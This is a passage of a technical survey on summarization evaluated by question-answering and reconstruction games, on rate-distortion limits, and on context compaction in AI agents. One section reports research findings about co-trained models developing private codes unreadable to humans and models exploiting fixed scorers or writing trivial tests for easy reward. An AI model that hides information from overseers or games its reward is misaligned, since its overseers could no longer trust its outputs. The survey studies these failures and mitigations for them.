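None of the penalties checks accuracy. The first author read 200 summaries from each of three systems without knowing which system had written them. Of the Summary Loop's summaries, 24% contradicted the article and 18% had at least one badly built sentence. The rates were 11% and 7% for an earlier system that mostly copied long passages, and 31% and 15% for another earlier system. These are one person's judgments, but some errors have a clear cause. One summary contained the right keywords but reversed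 their meaning, saying that British couples were "opting for religious ceremonies" when the article reported that religious services had fallen out of favor.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rewarded summarizers for producing what human raters preferred, and got nearly the opposite result. On Reddit posts, their summarizers copied whole sentences 71% of the time and were accurate in 26 of 30 cases. On news, they copied 98% of the time and were accurate in 29 of 30. The raters had been told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so copying was the safest strategy. The Summary Loop's word limit and keyword reward, by contrast, favored rewriting even when it introduced errors.

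### The case for freezing the questioner

Laban and colleagues froze their scoring models to prevent collusion, a risk Wang and Lee (2018) had already faced in *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks*. Wang and Lee trained a summarizer jointly with a second model that rebuilt the source from the summary, and warned that only the second model might be able to read the summaries. When they passed it the summarizer's word probabilities instead of the chosen words, the summarizer encoded hidden information about the source in the probabilities. They switched to passing the chosen words and added a third model trained to tell the summaries from human writing.

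*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) measures the effect of such private codes in a game where one model describes one of two pictures and another has to pick the right one. When the pair trained together with no requirement to use ordinary language, the second model succeeded 98% of the time on the harder pictures, while people reading the same messages succeeded 50% of the time, no better than chance. Fluent English didn't fully prevent the problem. In one case, the first model wrote that Mike had a hat, which was true of both pictures, yet the second model still chose correctly.

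A frozen partner can't learn a code of this kind, and in that experiment its success rate predicted human success better. But after training against it, human success rose from 69% to 75% for one describing model and fell from 71% to 68% for another.

Freezing the scoring model also leaves any flaws it has in place for the summarizer to exploit. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to simplify text and noted that it could exploit a fixed fluency score, for instance by changing capitalization. They added a second fluency judge that kept training on the model's latest output. *Calibrate your listeners!* (2021) reports a similar weakness in overconfident answerers and reduces it by using a group of answerers.

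The updated partner succeeds when the writer's message is understood, so a private code helps both models. The updated fluency judge is trained against the writer and gains nothing from such a code. A questioner that earns points when the summary fails is also an opponent, which makes collusion less likely, but a co-trained questioner can still fail in ways that don't involve collusion.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, studied this in mathematics, where a questioner was rewarded most for problems that split a solver's answers evenly. An ambiguous or contradictory problem can split answers as evenly as a hard one. Over five rounds of joint training, the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. A filter that kept only questions with moderate disagreement lowered the final share further, to 27.6%. The questions also became repetitive, with three types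 making up 59.5% of a sample. After ten rounds, the solver scored 11.57 points below the model it had started from, but with checks for validity and repetition, it scored 5.75 points above that model. A frozen copy of the original model checked for repetition.

In a summarization game, a questioner trained to find gaps could likewise learn to write ambiguous questions, or questions that the source doesn't answer. Each would count as an omission that no summary could avoid, however long. Rewarding the questioner for questions that the summary does answer could make the questions too easy. *Sci-CoE* (2026), on training models to check scientific answers, explains that a checker rewarded for agreement can settle on trivial tests that nearly everything passes.

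A fixed rule such as tf-idf masking avoids both problems but is predictable. A compromise is to train one side at a time. *Learning to Answer by Learning to Ask* (2019) trained a question writer using a frozen answerer, because updating both risked drift and instability. If the questioner and summarizer train together, the results in mathematics suggest keeping at least one frozen model to check the questions, for example by testing whether the full source answers them.

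### Later uses of the reward

*Keep it Simple* reused the coverage model but blanked out about 40% of the words, because a simplified text should keep most of the original's content. It also multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them, so high fluency could no longer make up for complete failure on another part. A text scored zero if it named a person, place or organization missing from the original, or if its length fell outside 0.6 to 1.5 times the original's.

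Other papers addressed the word limit and accuracy. The summarizer in *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization* (2022) takes the desired length as part of its input, so one model can serve several budgets. *Efficient and Interpretable Compressive Text Summarisation with Unsupervised Dual-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps a weighted sum of coverage and fluency but builds the summary only from words in the source, in their original order.

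Laban and colleagues proposed adding a fact-checking model to the reward. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) describes such a reward, given by a model that judges whether the source supports the summary. Training made summaries more consistent with their sources but could not remove errors that the judging model failed to detect.

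*MemTrain* (2026) applies the idea to the memory of AI agents. It blanks every mention of one name or number in a long document. A model reads the document in pieces, keeps a running memory, and then fills the blank from that memory alone. Unlike the Summary Loop's coverage model, it can't use visible text, but it is told from the start which blank it will have to fill.

*SUMONE* is closer to the Summary Loop. It hides a random half of an agent's history, in blocks of about 512 tokens. A frozen model then rebuilds the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible half. Hiding a quarter left too much visible for the summary to matter, and hiding three quarters made the task too hard. A judge scores how much of each hidden block the model recovered and how much of the rebuilt text the original supports. A summary that reversed a block's meaning should therefore lose points, which it might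 not have in the Summary Loop.

Random blanks give every block the same chance of being tested, regardless of its importance. A long printout from a tool fills many blocks, while a one-line instruction from the user takes up a small part of one, so omitting the instruction has little effect on the score.

On a web-search benchmark, an agent using SUMONE's summaries scored 0.48, compared with 0.52 when it kept its full history. With the same small summarizer, the agent scored 0.29 when the summarizer was untrained and 0.41 when it was rewarded according to a judge's overall opinion of each summary. This is good evidence for testing what can be recovered from a summary instead. On direct questions about long conversations, training raised the score only from 0.43 to 0.47, while the full history scored 0.77.

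## SummQ, where quiz writers test a summary of limited length

SummQ, introduced in *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tests a summary with questions, whereas the Summary Loop and SUMONE have a model rebuild missing text. Language models play every role in SummQ, each following a prompt that describes its job. By default, they are all GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

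SummQ doesn't train its models, so a summary improves only through their revisions. A shortcut can therefore spoil the summary of one document, but the models can't learn to reuse it on the next.

### One round

The summary writers and the quiz writers both start from the full document. SummQ uses either one model or three in each job. In the larger version, three models each draft a summary. A fourth merges the drafts, a fifth picks the best draft, and the three writers vote between the merged text and the best draft. The quiz writers work the same way and produce 30 questions, 10 each of multiple-choice, true-or-false and short-answer.

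One group of reviewers then checks the summary, and another checks the quiz. A complaint stands if at least two reviewers make it independently. If only one does, the reviewers debate it for one turn and vote.

Next, the answerer (the "examinee" in the paper) takes the quiz using only the summary. The writers receive the reviewers' complaints and the questions the answerer got wrong, and a new round begins. SummQ stops when no complaints remain. After three rounds, it stops and returns the latest drafts even if there are still complaints.

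The examinee can earn some points without the summary. It would guess an average of 5 true-or-false and 2.5 multiple-choice questions right, a quarter of the quiz. It may also already know the plot of a famous film. The Summary Loop subtracted what its coverage model could guess, but SummQ has no such step. The short-answer questions are harder to guess because the examinee must answer in words taken from the summary. Accuracy on those questions also rose more slowly from round to round.

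### The acceptance rule

The summary reviewers' prompt sets four conditions:

- The summary contains at least 90% of the key facts needed to answer the quiz.
- It does not invent anything or contradict the source.
- It is at most 25% of the source's tokens or at most 500 words.
- It is clear and coherent.

Because the third condition uses "or", a summary only has to meet the looser of its two limits. For a source of 100,000 tokens, that limit is 25,000 tokens, or about 20,000 English words. For a source of 1,000 words, it is 500 words, half of the original. The two limits are equal for a source of 2,000 words.

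| Source (words) | Longest summary allowed | Longest if the rule said "and" |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 500 |

A source of up to 500 words, such as the water notice, can be copied whole as its own summary. Longer sources cannot be copied in full, but for long documents the limit is too high to affect an ordinary summary. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) gives average lengths for two of the collections that SummQ was tested on. In MENSA, a set of film scripts, the average script has 39,808 tokens and the average human-written summary has 952. The limit, a quarter of the script, is 9,952 tokens, about ten times the length of the human summary. For the novels in BookSum, the limit is 22 times the length of the human summary.

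The smaller version of SummQ stayed far below the limit on MENSA. Its models generated a combined average of 6,970 tokens per film, including every draft, quiz and review.

The size of the quiz probably constrains the summary more than the limit does. If each answer takes 20 tokens, as in the water notice, 30 answers take 600 tokens. Any fact in the quiz would fit in the summary of a film script, so leaving one out always counts as a fault, much as it would with no limit. One missing fact can be enough to block acceptance, because a wrong answer from the examinee also counts as a complaint, even though the first condition seems to allow three missing facts out of 30.

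If the source is short or the answers are long, the quiz could require more information than the summary can hold. The reviewers would then complain about missing content if the summary was short and about length if it was long, and the prompts don't specify which matters more. The summary writers never see the numerical limit, only a request to be concise and any complaints about length. Unlike *GACC-Bench*, SummQ doesn't count tokens or cut off the excess, so if a summary is still too long after three rounds, SummQ outputs it unchanged.

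Stating the limit in the writers' prompt might not have helped much. When Kim and Kim asked a model for film summaries of 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 words, the summaries averaged 453, 540, 571 and 592 words.

### When the summary fails the quiz

The prompts show that SummQ revises the quiz as well as the summary. The quiz writers receive a list of questions that "could not be answered correctly based on the key information", which is the prompts' term for the summary. The quiz reviewers see the summary under the same name. Calling the summary "key information" makes it the standard for what is important, so a question that can't be answered from it looks like a bad question. The quiz writers are also told to avoid "trivial or overly detailed content", which gives them a reason to drop such a question.

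Suppose a summary of the water notice leaves out the streets, and the examinee fails a question about them. The summary writers can add the streets, or the quiz writers can replace the question with one about the shut-off time. Either change removes the complaint, but only adding the streets improves the summary. Although the paper calls the system adversarial, none of the prompts includes an instruction for the quiz writers to look for gaps in the summary.

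The quiz reviewers' instructions provide some protection. Questions must cover the beginning, middle and end of the document, and no two may ask about the same fact. About 30% should be easy, 50% medium and 20% hard. However, a hard question is defined as one that needs reasoning across several sentences, so the quiz writers can replace a hard question the summary can't answer with an equally hard one it can.

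Wang, Wu and colleagues report that the examinee's accuracy rose over the rounds, which could mean better summaries, easier quizzes or both. Testing the final summary with the first round's quiz would help separate these explanations. Some evidence suggests that the quizzes didn't simply become easier. At first, questions clustered at the start and end of the scripts, but by the third round more came from the middle.

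The same risk arises when one model writes both programs and tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Code-A1* that such a model can write trivial tests for its own programs and collect easy rewards. They split the jobs between two models and rewarded the tester for exposing defects. They also kept a "Mistake Book" of failed tests and removed a test only when a new program passed it. A similar list in SummQ would keep the question about the streets until a summary could answer it.

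Other projects change the question writer's reward. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, reward a test only if better programs tend to pass it and worse ones tend to fail it. By that standard, a quiz question that can be answered from every draft summary would get no reward. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a question gets no reward if a solver's repeated answers all agree or if none do. *D²Evo* (2026) gives the question writer real questions of medium difficulty as a guide.

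Rewards may matter less than a strict filter on which questions are admitted. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained a model to write short Python programs and predict their output. Their filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% with the filter, under every reward they tried, and fell below 1% without it. SummQ's quiz reviewers also act as a filter, but a weaker one, because they rely on a model's judgment and see the summary while judging the questions. However, SummQ's three rounds of revision leave much less room for drift than a training run.

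### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers tested SummQ on MENSA, BookSum and GovReport, a set of government reports. The table gives scores on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words.

| System | MENSA | BookSum | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 25.8 | 23.0 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5, single prompt | 37.4 | 24.0 | 41.5 |
| Best earlier multi-agent system | 34.3 | – | 47.9 |
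| Best fine-tuned model | 20.8 | 42.8 | 57.5 |
| SummQ, one model per job | 39.3 | 33.3 | 48.7 |
| SummQ, three models per job | 41.6 | 44.6 | 52.8 |

The larger version of SummQ scored highest on MENSA and BookSum, while models trained specifically for the task did better on GovReport. The larger version cost $14.45 per film, compared with $1.95 for the smaller version and $0.18 for a single prompt.

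To measure what the quiz contributed, the researchers removed the quiz writers, the quiz reviewers and the examinee. On MENSA, the smaller version's ROUGE-1 score fell by 5.00 points and the larger version's by 2.09. The quiz therefore accounts for only a small part of the larger version's 15.80-point lead over GPT-4o.

Most of that lead was there before the quiz could have had any effect. When the larger version stopped after one round, its summaries scored 38.14, which was 12.36 points above GPT-4o. At that stage, the summary writers had drafted, merged and voted, but hadn't received any complaints or failed questions. Three rounds raised the score to 39.49 without the quiz and to 41.58 with it. A fourth and fifth round made almost no difference.

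The pattern was similar with GPT-5 as the judge. It chose the larger version's summaries over GPT-4o's 77% of the time after one round and 80% after three. Against o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the figures were 66% and 74%.

### How much of the gain is length?

Wang, Wu and colleagues don't report how long SummQ's summaries were on the three benchmarks. Research on sentence compression had shown that longer output can raise scores by itself, and the baseline summaries were very short. GPT-4o wrote about 230 tokens per film, a quarter the length of the human summaries.

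GPT-4o's summaries, at 230 tokens, are short enough to limit its score. ROUGE-1 combines the share of the human summary's words that appear in the generated summary with the share of the generated summary's words that appear in the human one. Even if every word matched, a 230-token summary compared with a 952-token human summary could score only about 2 × 230 ÷ (230 + 952), or 39%. SummQ's average of 41.6% exceeds that maximum, so its summaries were almost certainly longer.

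The paper prints one set of summaries, for *Good Will Hunting*. GPT-4o's has about 165 words, o3's about 200 and SummQ's about 315. SummQ's summary includes more of the plot, such as the job offer from the National Security Agency. It also uses 18 words on an anecdote about a friend's cousin and an injured cat, but mentions the hero's childhood abuse only as "past traumas". Describing the abuse instead of the anecdote would have made a better summary of the same length, so this is a culpable omission. The limit was roughly 10,000 tokens, so the writers did not have to choose between the two.

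Kim and Kim measured how summary length affected their own summarizer's scores on MENSA. They used BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning instead of exact words. Summaries averaging 670 words scored 63.6, those averaging 891 words scored 65.7, and those averaging 1,621 words scored 62.9. The best-scoring summaries were close in length to the human ones, so a system can gain points just by moving closer to that length. On the same benchmark, the larger version of SummQ scored 3.1 points higher than GPT-4o on BERTScore. The two papers compute BERTScore with different models, so these differences aren't directly comparable.

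In the human evaluation, five PhD students compared summaries of 20 research papers on language processing. They preferred those from the larger version of SummQ to GPT-4o's 88% of the time and to o3's 82%. The SummQ summaries averaged 2,084 words, compared with 982 for GPT-4o and 1,450 for o3, and the students remarked on the difference. The researchers then had GPT-4o shorten SummQ's summaries to an average of 1,573 words, and the preference for them fell to 65% over GPT-4o and 60% over o3.

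Length therefore seems to explain much of the original preference, although shortening the summaries may also have made them worse in other ways. The comparison with o3 is fairer, since the shortened summaries were only 8% longer than o3's but 60% longer than GPT-4o's. But a 60% preference across 20 papers is weak evidence. If each paper counts once, SummQ won 12 of 20, and it would win at least that many about a quarter of the time if the two systems were equally good.

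## Rate-distortion curves for summaries

SummQ's lead over GPT-4o and o3 shrank when the researchers shortened its summaries. A curve of the loss at every length can show how much of such a lead comes from choosing better content and how much from writing more, which a comparison at one length can't. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, developed the theory of these curves in his work on compressing messages.

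### Shannon's function and its slope

Suppose someone has to shorten a source and may lose part of it, as long as the average loss stays below a chosen level D. TU Berlin's *The Rate-Distortion Function*, a textbook page, credits Shannon with finding the smallest possible rate in 1959:

R(D) = the minimum of I(X; Y), over all rules for producing Y from X with an average distortion of at most D.

The mutual information I(X; Y) between a source X and its shortened version Y is the number of bits by which Y reduces uncertainty about X. If X is one of four equally likely notices, the mutual information is 2 bits when Y identifies the notice, 1 bit when Y narrows the choice to two, and zero when Y is the same for all four.

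The curve plots rate on the horizontal axis and distortion on the vertical axis. At the left end, the summary is empty and the answerer can only guess. The curve falls steeply from there and then flattens, because the best summaries include the most valuable material first, until it reaches the right end, where the summarizer copies the source and loses nothing. For the water notice with a stochastic questioner, distortion is 35% at 40 tokens and 15% at 60.

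The slope of the curve shows how much each additional unit of length reduces distortion. The first 20 tokens about the water notice reduce it by 2 points per token, and the last 20 by 0.25 points per token. A summarizer penalized for length keeps writing as long as each new token reduces distortion by more than the penalty, which is why a penalty of 0.75 points per token had the same effect as a 60-token limit.

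Shannon's rate-distortion curve is convex because a summarizer can mix two strategies. Choosing between the best 40-token summary and the best 60-token summary by coin toss gives an average length of 50 tokens and an average distortion of 25%. This works only if the budget applies to the average, since a hard limit of 50 tokens rules out the 60-token summary.

### A limit for summarizers

In ordinary compression, a program turns the compressed file back into something like the original. A compressed photo can be an unreadable string of bits because people only look at the reconstruction. People read the summary of a news article directly, without reconstructing the article from it, so the summary's wording matters as well as its size.

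Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adapted Shannon's function to this case. They measure distortion directly between the summary S and the text T, and define the summarizer rate-distortion function as

R_S(D) = the minimum of I(S; T | ℓ(T)) ÷ L, over all summarizers with an average distortion of at most D.

Here ℓ(T) is the length of the text and L is the average length of all texts. The vertical bar means that the text's length is taken as known, so it doesn't count as information. Arda and Yener measure information in units of the most that one token can carry, so R_S(D) is a compression ratio.

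A summarizer with a fixed compression ratio and an average distortion of at most D must have a ratio of at least R_S(D). The proof relies on the number of possible summaries of a given length being limited.

Their example has four equally likely "texts" of four binary digits each and four permitted summaries: 0, 1, 00 and 111. Each text has one summary with zero distortion, and every other pairing has a distortion between 1 and 5. They build three summarizers, whose rate is the length of the longest summary divided by the length of the text:

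| 0000 becomes | 0001 becomes | 0011 becomes | 0111 becomes | Rate | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 00 | 00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 00 | 111 | 0.75 | 0 |

Telling four equally likely texts apart takes 2 bits, so the limit at zero distortion is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The last summarizer needs 0.75 because only one of the permitted summaries has two digits. At the other end of the curve, a summarizer that always writes 0 conveys nothing about the text. Its average distortion is 1.5, where the limit is zero.

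The last summarizer's average compression ratio is 0.44, below the limit of 0.5. This is possible because a summary's length also carries information. For example, the summaries 0 and 00 differ only in length. For summaries of varying length, Arda and Yener loosen the limit by one token for each batch of texts, which is a large change for a single four-digit text but a tiny one for a news article.

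To compute the curve, they adapt the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method from 1972. It finds one point at a time, working separately on texts of each length:

1. Choose a slope β, which is a negative number.
2. Give each summary an arbitrary probability for each text.
3. Calculate r(s), how often each summary s would occur across all texts.
4. Make the new probability of s for text t proportional to r(s) × e^(β × d(s, t)), where d is the distortion.
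5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the probabilities settle, then calculate the rate and the distortion.

The factor r(s) favors summaries that suit many texts, which keeps the rate low, while the exponential factor reduces the weight of poor matches. Summaries are vague when β is close to zero and accurate when it is strongly negative. Since β measures rate per unit of distortion, the matching penalty per unit of length is 1 ÷ |β|.

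The algorithm needs the probability of every text and the distortion of every possible summary, which is impractical for real language. CNN/DailyMail, a collection of about 300,000 news articles, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, enough for 10⁵⁰ different strings of ten words. Arda and Yener therefore use a language model to turn each article into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. They measure distortion as the squared distance between the embeddings of the summary and the article.

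They also assume that the embeddings follow a normal distribution, for which a method called reverse water-filling gives the limit. Embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. The method sets an error level c and ignores any direction whose variance is below c. It describes every other direction just precisely enough to reduce the error to c, which requires a rate of ½ log(variance ÷ c). Lowering c includes more directions, much as a larger budget lets a summary include more facts.

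Arda and Yener tested this on 11,490 articles averaging 965 tokens, with three summarizers and target ratios from 0.01 to 0.5. The two summarizers trained on CNN/DailyMail performed about equally well, and the third, trained on other data, did worse. They judged the computed curve a plausible lower limit for all three. However, the curve fails near zero distortion, where the formula requires an infinite rate even though copying the article achieves zero distortion at a ratio of 1.

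The height of the curve also depends on how the embeddings are made. When Arda and Yener averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in an article, the articles looked more alike and the limit came out lower. They considered it too low and used the embedding of a single special token instead. That may be the better choice, but the distance between a summarizer and the "limit" partly depends on it.

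### Counting unanswered questions

Questions give a distortion measure that is easier to interpret. In *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory*, Claypoole, Gong and colleagues (2025) represent a document as a structured set of question-answer pairs. Distortion is the percentage of questions that a summary leaves unanswered, and the rate is the summary's length in words. Measuring a summarizer at several lengths gives what they call an operational curve. At each length, the curve shows the lowest distortion measured at that length or any shorter one, so it never rises as length increases.

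In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) measured such curves on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 broke each passage into a hierarchy of statements, from main points down to details, and wrote multiple-choice questions about the statements. Various models then summarized the passages at increasing lengths, and GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions from the summaries.

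With budgets under 300 words, small models such as GPT-5-nano did about as well as larger ones. Above 500 words, the small models made little use of the extra space, and their distortion stayed roughly level. The larger models' curves were generally steeper. A test at 300 words would therefore have missed most of the difference. Some curves rose in places, meaning a longer summary led to worse answers. Gong and colleagues suggest that contradictions or invented details in the longer summaries may have confused the answerer.

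They also propose an ideal curve for comparison. They count the words needed to state each fact, sort the facts from shortest to longest, and take the total for the k shortest facts as the minimum length for answering k questions. This treats all questions at the same level of the hierarchy as equally important, so the ideal summary includes a trivial five-word fact before a crucial 20-word one. It also assumes that each fact needs its own statement, so a real summary can sometimes beat the ideal by combining facts. In the Summary Loop's article about Chile, for example, one short sentence could have reported both cancelled summits.

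The choice of questions therefore determines which omissions count as distortion. If the water company's staff asked most of the questions, the contractor might be the most important detail to keep and the bottled water the least. The curve and the best summary at each length would then change, even though the notice stayed the same. Gong and colleagues plot separate curves for main points and details, and let the weight of each depend on the task.

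### Knowing the question in advance

A summarizer that knows the question can leave out whatever isn't needed to answer it. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish et al., 2024) calculates how much this helps. Prompt compression shortens the text that a language model receives, usually by deleting tokens, and the result doesn't have to be readable to people. Nagle and colleagues treat the answerer as fixed and look for the lowest distortion that any compressor could achieve at a given average compression ratio.

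For each source, a compressor assigns probabilities to the possible shortened versions. Average length and average distortion are both weighted sums of those probabilities, so finding the best compressor is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Nagle and colleagues solve it with a length price λ. For each source, they find the version with the lowest value of

distortion + λ × compression ratio.

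Varying λ then traces out the whole curve.

The researchers first tested this on strings of four to ten binary digits, with questions such as whether a string was a palindrome. The best possible compressor that knew the question did much better than the best possible one that didn't know it. Most existing methods were far from both limits. Only their method, which saw the question and could vary the compression ratio, beat the limit for compressors that didn't know the question.

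The ordinary-language experiment used ten passages of at most 15 tokens, with four questions each. Deleting tokens from a 15-token passage can produce 2¹⁵, or 32,768, versions, few enough to test them all. The answerer did better with the best versions than with the full passage, using about 70% fewer tokens when the compressor knew the question and about 40% fewer when it didn't. This is another exception to the assumption that an answerer never does better with less text. But the search picked the versions that worked best with this answerer, so some of the gain may come from its quirks.

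In a questioner-summarizer game, the summarizer writes before seeing the question, so the fair standard is the rate-distortion curve for compressors that don't know the question. Comparing a general summary with the shortest answer to one known question would make many unavoidable omissions look like mistakes.

### Limited memory and confident errors

A small budget can also lead to false answers. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies a model with limited memory that must recognize a set of true statements among a vast number of plausible false ones. The true statements are random facts, like phone numbers, that the model can't guess from patterns. The model gives each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1 and is graded by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

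One might expect the best strategy to be forgetting some facts or expressing doubt. Guo and Li prove that it is instead to give every true statement the same high confidence, give most false ones zero, and give a fraction q of false ones the same high confidence as the facts. The memory needed is

bits per fact = log₂(1 ÷ q).

Each extra bit per fact halves the share of false statements the model accepts, but never reduces it to zero. With 5 bits per fact, the model accepts 1 in 32 false statements. With 10 bits, it accepts about 1 in 1,000, which is still around a million errors in a billion.

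No confidence threshold can reject false statements that have the same score as the facts without also rejecting the facts. Similarly, a guard who remembers only a short code for each guest, instead of a full name, will admit every guest but also any stranger whose name produces the same code. Being stricter doesn't help, because the guard can't tell those strangers from the guests.

Experiments roughly matched the theory. Guo and Li trained small models to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters, and some false strings received the same high scores as true ones. One of these models stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 book or ID numbers, and it came within 14–22% of the minimum.

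The theorem concerns facts stored in a model's weights, so it doesn't directly apply to written summaries. *The Cost of Compression*, another paper from 2026, also treats limited memory as only one cause of hallucination. But summaries can fail in a similar way. Suppose a water notice lists 30 affected streets and the summarizer shortens the list to "streets near the station". An answerer will correctly say that each of the 30 is affected, but may say the same about a nearby street that isn't. Questions about the listed streets would never reveal the error, so the questioner also needs to ask about unlisted streets.

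He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, found that such errors are common when small models shorten documents to help answer a known question. Among the failures they attributed to the shortened text, the text contained a wrong answer in 36.3%, gave no answer in 33.3% and lacked details in 30.4%. A curve that counts only incorrect answers treats these failures alike, although a wrong answer in the text can do more harm than no answer.

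### Rare losses and unknown limits

Average distortion can hide a rare but serious omission. Suppose a summary of a patient's record leaves out a penicillin allergy, and one question in 200 is about allergies. The omission adds only 0.5 points to the distortion, the same as any other detail that people ask about equally often. Weighting questions by the harm of a wrong answer would make this omission add more to the distortion, but someone has to choose the weights.

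An average over many documents can also hide a few very bad summaries. The information theorist Victoria Kostina has studied a stricter requirement, under which distortion may exceed a set level only with a small probability, such as 1 in 1,000. For long sequences of independent items compressed together, this requires about the same rate as a limit on the average, because variation between items averages out. It averages out less in a single short document. A worst-case bound is stricter still because it allows no exceptions.

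A measured curve shows the distortion one summarizer achieved with one answerer, and the theoretical minimum may be much lower. In experiments by He and colleagues, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 summarizer with a 7-billion-parameter one made answers 1.6 times as accurate, with summaries less than a quarter as long. A reader who took the smaller model's curve as the limit would wrongly attribute to the budget some losses that a better model could avoid.

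Estimated limits can be wrong too. Nagle and colleagues couldn't test every shortened version of long stories, so they searched for good ones with about 4,000 trials per source. At most compression ratios, some existing methods that didn't know the question did better than the estimated optimum from this search.

When the lowest possible loss at a given length is unknown, finding a better summary of the same length proves that the summarizer could have avoided some of the loss, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the loss was unavoidable.

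## Context compaction as a game with a bit budget

Mathematicians have worked out the lowest possible loss at a given length for some narrow kinds of question. Tirmazi and colleagues apply these results to compaction, in which an AI agent replaces its long working history with a shorter text and continues from there.

Agents compact their context because a language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. An agent can keep its full history on disk, but summarizing all of it for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reading the history would cost $8 and writing a 100,000-token summary another $5, and the writing alone would take about 26 minutes. Most agents therefore continue from the last summary, and whatever it left out never reaches the model.

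### Selecting and writing

Tirmazi and colleagues define two games. In the Context Selection Game, the source is a set of separate items, such as error messages or instructions, and each item has a size. The game has three moves:

1. An adversary fixes the items and their sizes.
2. The summarizer sees the items and keeps some of them, with a total size no larger than the budget.
3. The questioner picks a question, and the kept items earn a score from 0 to 1 for how well they answer it.

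The error is 1 minus the score. Both sides know the budget, the possible questions and the way the questioner will choose among them.

In the Context Generation Game, the summarizer can write any message that fits the budget, and an answerer uses it to answer the question. The message can contain words that don't appear in the source, and it can pack several items into less space than they would take separately. The order of the items can also carry information. Five facts have 120 possible orders, so their order can convey almost seven bits.

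Both games describe how real products compact context. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a model write a summary, which is generation. A tool from the software company LangChain drops old messages, which is selection. Anthropic's Claude Code combines the two.

The questioner is stochastic or oblivious, as in the first water example, but the source now varies too. In the stochastic case, the error is averaged over both sources and questions, so a summarizer can do very badly on a rare source and still have a low error. In the oblivious case, the adversary picks the worst source and the worst question, and the error is averaged only over the summarizer's random choices. A budget large enough for the oblivious case is therefore enough for every stochastic case.

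### Alice, Bob and the smallest budget

The main theorem links the generation game to communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem together. In the one-way version, Alice and Bob each hold some information, Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob announces an answer.

*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives examples at both extremes. If Bob only has to say whether he and Alice hold an even number of 1s in total, Alice only needs to send one bit. In the Index problem, Alice holds a string of n bits, and Bob has to name the bit at a position that only he knows. Because Alice doesn't know the position, she can't do better than sending the whole string.

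To see why, suppose she sends only n − 1 bits. She then has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible messages for 2ⁿ possible strings, so at least two strings share a message. If Bob's position is one where those two strings differ, his answer will be wrong for one of them. *KVMem* (2026) similarly argues that if two of an agent's histories compact to the same text, no answerer can reliably answer a question about the difference between them. Roughgarden shows that the message must still grow in proportion to n even when Bob may be wrong a third of the time.

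If Bob could send his position first, a million-bit string would require only 20 bits from him and one from Alice. Like the Index problem, compaction takes many bits because the summarizer has to write before the question arrives.

The one-way communication complexity of a problem, for a given error, is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error at or below that level. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this length equals the smallest budget in the matching generation game:

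1. Give Alice the source and Bob the question. Count Bob's error as 1 minus the score that his answer would earn in the game.
2. Suppose nobody makes random choices. The summarizer is then a rule that turns each source into a message of at most B bits, and the answerer is a rule that turns a message and a question into an answer. Alice and Bob need exactly the same two rules. Every strategy for the game is therefore also a strategy for Alice and Bob, and the reverse, with the same error for every source and question.
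3. A random strategy uses coin tosses to choose one such pair of rules. If Alice and Bob use the same tosses, their error matches the game's for every outcome, so the average errors match too.
4. Because the errors match for every source and question, they match on average over any distribution (the stochastic case) and at their worst (the oblivious case). A budget of B bits is therefore enough for the game exactly when a message of B bits is enough for Alice and Bob.

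The proof mostly just renames the players, but it lets designers look up budgets that others have already calculated. It assumes that the answerer knows the results of the summarizer's coin tosses without using any of the budget. Two programs can meet this condition by starting from the same random seed.

### When writing beats selecting

Suppose a water company gives each of the 1,024 streets it serves a 10-bit number. A notice can list any of the streets as losing supply, and the only question is which ones it lists. A summarizer that can only select has to keep the number of every listed street, which takes 10,240 bits if the notice lists them all. A summarizer that can write freely can write 1 for each listed street and 0 for each other street, in a fixed order. This code, called an indicator vector, takes 1,024 bits for any notice.

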